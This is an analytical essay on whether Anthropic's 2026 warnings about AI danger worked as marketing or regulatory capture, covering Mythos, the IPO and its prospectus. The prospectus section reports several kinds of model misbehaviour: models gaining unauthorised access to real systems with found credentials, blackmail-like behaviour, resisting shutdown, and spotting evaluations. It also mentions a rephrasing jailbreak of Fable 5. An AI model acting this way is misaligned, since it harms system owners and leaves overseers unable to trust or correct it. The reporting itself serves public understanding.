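Many people suspected exaggeration, including Altman, who called the announcement fear-based marketing. The AI critic Gary Marcus passed on a sceptic's complaint that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves and that Anthropic seemed to be "planting seeds in the hype garden." He added in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI did not need to be generally intelligent to do harm. The podcaster Rob Wiblin made an explainer video about Mythos within days of the announcement, and critics told him it was alarmist. He replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put himself at "50/50."

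Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the outsiders who got to test Mythos Preview, and it found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already moving quickly. But the institute could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems. Quinn emphasised this limitation in a report for the technology site Digit.

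The most useful assessment was *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on 11 June 2026. It separates two skills that Anthropic's announcement had treated as one. An attacker needs both to discover a flaw and to exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take it over.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had reported that the two models were roughly equal. Epoch AI explained that some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, and others were so easy for both models that they could not show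 a difference.

The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The $100 million in credits could explain part of the rise, since people who spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them. Earlier models might also have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the project had used before.

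Epoch AI also cited favourable reports from the partners, who found that the model raised fewer false alarms than earlier ones and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight, but Mozilla and Cloudflare were also positive. The review concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but left open how much better it was at finding flaws.

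This matters for the marketing charge because an accurate warning affects investors in the same way as a good product. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, people had good reason to think better of Anthropic. The warning may have drawn their attention to this, but a cheerful announcement with the same test results might have done the same.

#### The sales and the shutdown

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, compared with $787 million a year earlier, according to Randall. It had grown by 144% in three months. Very little of this can have come from Mythos Preview, which only about 50 organisations could use until June, with free credits covering much of that use. The announcement may have encouraged other customers to buy Anthropic's ordinary models. But businesses were already buying a great deal of Claude for programming, and the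 revenue figures do not distinguish those sales from any that the announcement prompted.

On June 9 Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and a more widely available model called Fable 5. Three days later it took both offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Media reports traced the order to Amazon researchers, who had found that they could get information about software flaws out of Fable 5 just by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House.

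Anthropic now had to argue that its product was less frightening than the government thought. It said that the flaws Fable 5 had revealed were minor and that competing models, including GPT-5.5, would provide the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which described the ability as normal in any model that can write secure code. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, argued that a company that builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest, and that Anthropic was damaging its own future share price by fighting the government.

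Officials might have acted on the Amazon finding even if Anthropic had said nothing in April. But Anthropic had spent two months telling them that models of this kind threatened national security, so it must have been hard to persuade them that this one did not. A company that issues a warning can't ensure that only investors believe it. The order did not last, and by October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. In the terms of the invented example, restrictions had come, but they were temporary and cost far less than half the company's value.

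### What happened to share prices

Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in September, so the company had no stock market price for Coxon's thread on the 8th to move. The nearest thing to a market test came after Saturday the 12th, when Amodei published his essay calling on companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Altman and Musk supported him. AI shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday the 14th, which counts against the idea that warnings raise their price.

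Shares in the Japanese investment group SoftBank fell 10%, those in the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix more than 6%, and those in the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML more than 4%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNBC. In New York, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

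But shares in the AI companies Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose, while Nvidia, which sells the chips that train and run AI models, fell more than 3%. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explained the split by noting that Nvidia needs AI companies to keep spending on the industry's expansion, while those companies could profit by cutting back. According to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), the broker Bernstein thought the alarm was excessive because a slowdown is not a halt and most demand for AI chips comes from running existing models.

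So investors seem to have treated the essay as news about spending rather than as an advertisement for AI. This counts against a simple version of the benefit claim, in which frightening talk raises the price of everything connected with AI. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which buys enormous amounts of computing power and might, like Meta, have looked more profitable if everyone slowed down together. The day also tested the reaction to a proposal to slow down, rather than to Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, which was by then six days old.

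Even SoftBank's fall has more than one possible explanation. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so its shares are close to a bet on an AI lab. But Altman had also said that weekend that a listing now would be "ill-advised", and SoftBank's shareholders may have been reacting to the delay.

#### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Talk of a $2 trillion valuation was common well before Coxon resigned. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected it. These backers owned shares, so they had a financial reason to talk up the price. Their optimism continued after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay. In mid-September Anthropic was still considering a valuation of about $2 trillion, and a month later an early investor predicted $2.4 trillion (Tully, 2026, *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop,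 topping SpaceX*).

Expectations for Anthropic's valuation then fell. By late October, Reuters was giving a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and some talk was of about $1 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On 10 November, Anthropic announced a price range that valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX*, called this both a nearly unprecedented feat and a disappointment.

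The expected price of Anthropic shares fell by about a third in the autumn of 2026, when the warnings were louder than ever. That is evidence against the idea that warnings reliably raise valuations, but it doesn't show that they lowered the price, because much else was going wrong at the time.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion. One venture capitalist told Forlini that the slowdown and the company's vast spending on computing had made buyers hesitate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and on an impressive new model from OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked Anthropic down by about 4% on the revenue news. He thought the fall would have been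 larger if people had not already known that Anthropic was having a difficult period.

The wider market had also fallen, with the Nasdaq down 5.5% in a week. Democrats had made large gains in the midterm elections, and investors had begun to expect stricter regulation and more trouble building data centres. Nvidia was in turmoil over a possible spying scandal involving its chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, adds that these events came on top of earlier fears about AI safety, which Anthropic itself had often voiced. The warnings are therefore one of several possible causes of the lower price, and nobody has measured how much they contributed.

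Several investors told Forlini there was also a tactical reason to aim low, since a modest price would leave room for the shares to jump on the first day and bring good publicity. If they were right, the range reflected Anthropic's selling strategy as much as what people thought the company was worth.

#### The first day of trading

Demand was strong. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, up from the 825 million it first offered, at a price above the top of its range. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, took this as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI shares. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the offer price.

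The opening price on 19 November briefly made Anthropic worth $2.01 trillion, the figure its backers had talked about in August. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at the closing price at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The higher closing valuation implies about 18 billion shares and the lower about 13 billion, so presumably only the higher one is fully diluted.

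Anthropic's shares rose 17% on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, as EconoTimes noted, and worries about AI pushed other American indexes to seven-month lows. Someone who believes the warnings benefit Anthropic could point out that investors had heard for months that its technology might end the world, and still bought its shares while selling other stocks.

There are more ordinary explanations for the jump in Anthropic's share price. Companies that price their shares to leave room for a jump often get one. Anthropic was also the first major AI lab to list, so people who wanted to own shares in one had no alternative. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In the last days before pricing, Anthropic's sales pitch was optimistic, with Amodei promising an "age of miracles" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic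 IPO set to price at the top of its range*). The warnings may already have raised demand by then, but if Amodei thought fear sold shares, it was strange to switch to optimism just before pricing.

### Why a rising value does not show cause

Anthropic's value rose by more than half between May and November, while its leaders and staff issued repeated warnings. The growth of its business can explain much of that rise. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, went from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October. Even investors who had never heard a warning about extinction would have paid more for a company growing that fast.

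Better models could also have caused both the warnings and the revenue. When a model improves sharply at programming, customers buy more of it, and researchers who already feared such progress become more afraid. Value and warnings then rise together even if neither affects the other. Something like this probably happened with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, its skill at attacking software came from its general skill at writing code.

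To show that the warnings themselves added value, a critic would need to know what Anthropic would have been worth without them. A price jump within minutes of a warning, with no other news at the time, would be decent evidence. So would an experiment that gave two groups of buyers the same test results and told only one group that the product was dangerous. The market movements of 2026 are much less clear evidence than either of these would be.

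OpenAI offers a rough comparison. Its leaders called for a slowdown in the same months as Anthropic's, and Coxon accused both companies in the same thread. OpenAI still put off its listing and had to lower the valuation it was seeking from private investors. This suggests that frightening talk is not a dependable way to attract money, though the two companies differ in many ways, so it does not prove that warnings bring no benefit to the firms that issue them.

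## How a warning could shape regulation and public attention

Even if sounding dangerous wins an AI company no customers or investors, the company could still gain from how governments react. Some restrictions hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself, and a firm that expects such rules has a reason to welcome them. The invented example above omits this possible gain because it counts restrictions only as a loss.

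### The argument from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they should restrain. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere applied the idea to AI in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), eight days after Coxon's thread. He wrote that a frightened government puts up "regulatory walls" that well-funded companies can climb but new competitors can't, which could explain why industry leaders would ask for regulation.

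If a safety law made every AI developer spend $30 million a year on testing, audits and lawyers, the expense would equal about four hours of Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with sales of $20 million would have to close or sell itself. Anthropic would dislike the expense, but it might consider $30 million a low price for having fewer rivals.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic in a reply on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," and that it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.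 The first claim is about Anthropic's intentions and the second is about effects, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". Hoffman said his firm had invested in Anthropic, and Sacks had a background in funding start-ups, so neither man was disinterested.

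### Who would have paid

Whether a rule protects large companies depends mostly on whom it covers. The best-known state law that Anthropic supported is California's Senate Bill 53, which the company endorsed in September 2025, shortly before the governor signed it. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in the example would almost certainly have no duties under the law. Such a law raises Anthropic's costs without burdening small rivals, which is the opposite of the effect LaBossiere describes.

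The threshold does not completely refute the argument. A growing company would reach $500 million in revenue at about the time it became a serious competitor, and legislators could later lower the figure. If many states pass different laws, a small firm would also have to pay someone to check that it is exempt from each one. Sacks's complaint about a frenzy of state rules is stronger on this last point than against the California law.

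The large companies also disagreed about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. It would be strange for Brockman to fund a campaign against strict laws if frightening the public into regulation protected every big lab.

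Amodei has wanted lawmakers to move faster. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But his impatience is weak evidence of his motive, because someone who feared the technology and someone who wanted regulation to keep out competitors would both be impatient.

The proposals for a slowdown support the capture argument better than the California law does. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If the leading labs released new models less often, their existing products would stay competitive for longer and each lab could spend less on the race. The word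 "lawful" matters because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A newcomer outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, but if a government imposed the same pace on everyone, the leading companies might keep their lead.

*Is AI really getting out of control?* (September 2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, treats Anthropic's warning as serious but objects to using it "as cover for entrenching US labs". This position is sensible because a slowdown could be necessary for safety and still benefit the companies that are ahead.

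### What governments did in the autumn

If the companies were trying to frighten Washington into creating regulatory barriers, they had achieved little by the end of 2026. When Coxon resigned, the United States had no mandatory national rules for advanced AI. It had a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine new models for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal that would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal, which would have overridden the kind of law that Anthropic had supported.

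On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's thread, President Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it cannot be enforced in court, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

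The accord does not hinder start-ups, because new companies do not have to sign it and the six large companies that did sign bear the cost of the auditors. The outcome fits a different kind of capture fairly well, one in which alarmed politicians let an industry police itself instead of passing a law. But Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and the summer's break-ins would have called for some response even if no executive had mentioned extinction. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation too much, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and he had no obvious reason to ask for more if Anthropic had been using fear to obtain light rules.

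TheWrap reported that two Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari, reposted Coxon's warning and called for more oversight, and that Casar had recently introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders for an outright ban. A ban would keep newcomers out of the market, but it would also shut down the research that Anthropic's valuation depends on.

Politicians' responses in 2026 ranged from a page of voluntary promises to a proposed ban, and hardly any resembled a costly rule that only rich companies could meet. This doesn't rule out an attempt at regulatory capture, since lobbying campaigns often fail.

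### What Anthropic's safety positions cost it

Anthropic lost business and political goodwill over the same period. These losses had different causes, and only some had much to do with its warnings, but Anthropic's defenders often cite them as proof that the warnings do not benefit the company.

The most expensive dispute was with the Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned mass spying on Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to include permission for "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the appeal court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused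 on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

Trump had meanwhile told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But on 25 September a panel of the appeal court in Washington upheld the department's decision two to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree,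 because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was over two contract terms about surveillance and weapons. Anthropic lost the business by acting on a safety position, not by warning of doom, since Amodei could have held all his views about extinction and still signed Hegseth's contract. The district court's finding of retaliation does suggest that Anthropic's public statements made its treatment worse, though the appeal panel accepted the department's security reasons. The company told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the case ended.

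The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had yet another cause. On 12 June, the Commerce Department banned foreign users from the models. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

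A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling weaknesses in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust in the company (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). His administration was already at odds with Anthropic, so his charge deserves some scepticism, but he was criticising the company's conduct, not its predictions. OpenAI had said less publicly about hacking that spring, yet it too agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). Officials were evidently worried about what such models could do, whoever made them. Anthropic's announcement in April may have sharpened that worry but was probably not the main cause.

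The warnings are much more directly connected to the political hostility. Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, months before the Pentagon dispute, citing its "fear-mongering" and its support for regulation. The following September, Basu called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", a favourite villain of Trump's supporters. Nobody has estimated the financial cost of this hostility to Anthropic. But a company that hopes to capture its regulators usually courts them, and Anthropic had spent a year antagonising the administration that would write any federal rules. If Anthropic was seeking capture, it was either doing so badly or counting on the states or a later president.

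### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

AI companies could also benefit if talk of extinction drew attention away from damage their products already do. LaBossiere calls the doomsday scenario a "scary red herring" and lists harms it might hide, including theft, violations of privacy, bias, the exploitation of workers and environmental damage. He thinks it would also give politicians cover, because they could pass a law against doomsday and leave those harms alone. He compares this to getting away with a robbery by threatening people with murder.

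The argument is older than the 2026 listings. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such editorials assume that people who worry about one danger will worry less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 participants and published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

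Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, which stopped them from choosing convenient ones afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much the outcomes would matter.

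The frightening headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, although those ratings should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

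One result does suggest that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and asked each of them to rate every kind of outcome, whereas the second had asked for only one rating of each type. It found a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, though the paper's title is firmer than its mixed results.

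These experiments also miss part of what critics mean by distraction. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but newspaper space and legislative time are limited, and a parliament that debates superintelligence may have no time left for biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines once also cannot reproduce the effect of months of alarming news. The data do support Hoes's more modest statement, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Testing LaBossiere's suspicion about politicians requires other evidence, such as a count of the bills and hearings on privacy or bias before and after each surge in extinction warnings.

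Later research suggests that warnings about extinction may be a poor way to distract people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They found that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper appeared ten months before Coxon's thread, which reached a far larger audience than any earlier warning, so its conclusion may need revising. Even so, in the month of the thread most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, which is an objection to what the industry is doing now.

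### Darren Jones's letter

In the week of Coxon's thread, the British Labour politician Darren Jones wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. He said the debate ranged from fears about "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before the companies' listings, but "either way, governments must now step in." City AM reports that he wanted a new multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence but did not think governments should ban innovation.

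Other politicians wanted to go further. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. At the end of November Burnham said he would seek a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026), which is closer to what Jones had asked for.

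Jones's reasoning is appealing, but as it stands it does not justify a treaty. A real danger and an invented one both call for government action, but of different kinds. If superintelligence could end humanity, a treaty on its development makes sense, but if companies invented the danger to sell shares, the obvious remedy is to punish them for misleading investors. A treaty would then waste effort and, if LaBossiere is right about regulatory walls, might even reward those companies.

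Under Serazio's version of the charge, a warning can be both good marketing and true. A government convinced that a warning was marketing would still have to find out whether the danger was real.

Jones's case is stronger if it rests on uncertainty rather than on "either way". The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, relies on the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that standard, a government can suspect the companies of exaggerating and still prepare in case they are right. LaBossiere similarly argues that if a neighbour insists a project in his house may blow up the street, and nobody else can tell whether he is mistaken, the other residents should stop him. But this argument only works if the danger is a realistic possibility, and it doesn't establish how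 much precaution is worthwhile.

Independent testing of new models before their release would be useful whichever account is correct, because testers may find real dangers in time and can say so if companies are exaggerating. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this work, as it did with Mythos Preview. But City AM, citing the Financial Times, reported that the institute had not received access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

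## What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Most of Anthropic's warnings came in essays, posts and interviews, where exaggerating or leaving something out carried little legal risk. But Anthropic wrote the prospectus of 26 October 2026 for people deciding whether to buy its shares, who could sue if it misled them.

### The rules for a prospectus

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the company's filing misstated something important or left out a fact that buyers needed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the officers who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they checked it with reasonable care. The SEC reviews the filing but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that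 no regulator has approved the shares or confirmed the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

Companies must describe whatever makes their shares a risky investment. They also benefit from doing so, because courts are slower to call an optimistic forecast misleading when specific warnings accompany it. Lawyers therefore have more reason to add a warning than to remove one. Anthropic sold about $81.3 billion of shares, which is roughly the most that buyers could recover under this part of the law if the shares became worthless. If leaving out one warning added a one in a thousand chance of having to pay that much, the omission would cost about $81 million on average. Including the warning would cost less unless it lowered the $83 share price by more than about 8 cents.

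Companies can also be sued for presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing privacy failures as a future risk after it had discovered one. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has to disclose past incidents as well as possible future ones.

In a 2015 case about a securities offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion that the company does not hold can be false, though. If Anthropic's managers wrote "we believe that AI could kill everyone" without believing it, they would take a legal risk that they do not take in an interview.

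### What a company may say before it sells

The same law limits promotion outside the prospectus. Until a company files publicly, it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Anthropic published its June announcement under Rule 135, which allows only a few facts about a planned offering, and used about half of it to explain that it was not making an offer. Its October notice added that the company would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus".

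Exceptions allow a company to keep publishing ordinary business news and to sound out large investors in private. In August Gizmodo, citing CNBC, described apparent meetings in San Francisco before the listing and reported that the prospectus would list public hostility to AI as a key risk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its filing and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts its road show, a tour of sales presentations to investors. Anthropic announced its price range on 10 November, 15 days after it filed.

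Breaking these rules can delay a listing or entitle buyers to their money back. In 2004 Google attached a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found the interview had broken the law.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published the day after Coxon's thread, gave reasons to doubt the staging claim. That week Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. State of AI argued that no bank preparing a huge listing would want that headline, and that companies normally spend money to suppress such messages. Anthropic had also not responded, which looked more like surprise than planning.

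This argument works well for Hubinger's post but less well for Anthropic as a whole. Three days later, while the company still had only a confidential draft with the SEC, Amodei published his own essay of nearly 4,000 words about slowing down AI. The essay was not an offer of shares, but a more nervous company would have held it until after the listing, so Anthropic's lawyers evidently were not keeping everybody quiet.

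Coxon's thread also put the listing at risk. Sacks said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nobody paused it, but arranging the thread as a publicity stunt would have been a big risk.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also owns an AI company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

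The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. It was nearly three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, though nobody accuses Quantinuum of endangering humanity, so length is a poor measure of how much a section warns of catastrophe. Many of Anthropic's pages deal with money, including about $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which it must pay for even if customers don't want the computing power. Anthropic also told investors that much of its revenue comes from a few large customers and sales channels.

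The sentence that most reports quoted is 61 words long, less than 0.1% of the section. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints it in full. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders such as researchers and regulators. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and run it without suitable safeguards, especially if someone misuses it or gives it great autonomy.

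#### Losing track of the models

Anthropic gave more detail about how it might lose oversight of its own work. It told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model whose goals differed from those Anthropic intended could undermine the work meant to detect that problem. It could also put weaknesses into the company's systems or the training of later models.

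Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a related warning that a flaw in today's models could pass to their successors and compound, making it hard to find or fix. Anthropic also admitted that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its rate of development "until after it has occurred". This is close to Coxon's fear about recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic's wording is much calmer.

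Testing may not catch these problems. Reuters saw a version of the prospectus in September, and The Straits Times (2026) carried its report under the headline *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In that version, Anthropic wrote that models may know when they are being evaluated, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Anthropic added that some abilities might come to light only after a model's release and a serious incident. By Mills's account, the company also warned that models working on their own might do more than human reviewers could check.

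Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

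The accounts of these incidents are better evidence than the sentence about extinction because they make specific claims about past events, which investigators could check and shareholders could sue over if they were false. They make it harder to dismiss every story about a misbehaving model as publicity, though they do not establish that AI could kill everyone.

#### Insurance and backlash

In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is one of the filing's more practical warnings for shareholders, because an ordinary company has to pay for a large uninsured loss from its own funds. Anthropic also wrote that a serious incident involving any advanced AI might set off a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models did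 not cause it.

Anthropic also listed risks from its safety positions. It warned that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. It described safety work as "resource-intensive" and called the returns on it unclear. The version that Reuters saw did not include the amount Anthropic spends on safety research, though the company had said in September that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

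The cover of the filing makes a similar point in legal language. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Investors therefore had notice that the company might sometimes put that purpose ahead of their profits.

### Extreme or evasive?

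Mills called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern times to give investors such extreme existential warnings. Nolan used almost the same words but added "perhaps". Reuters reported more cautiously that few companies, if any, had suggested to investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". He noted that it mentioned existential risk briefly, "only in the passive voice", and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering matters. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. In his view, it had also understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which might put off investors who want dividends.

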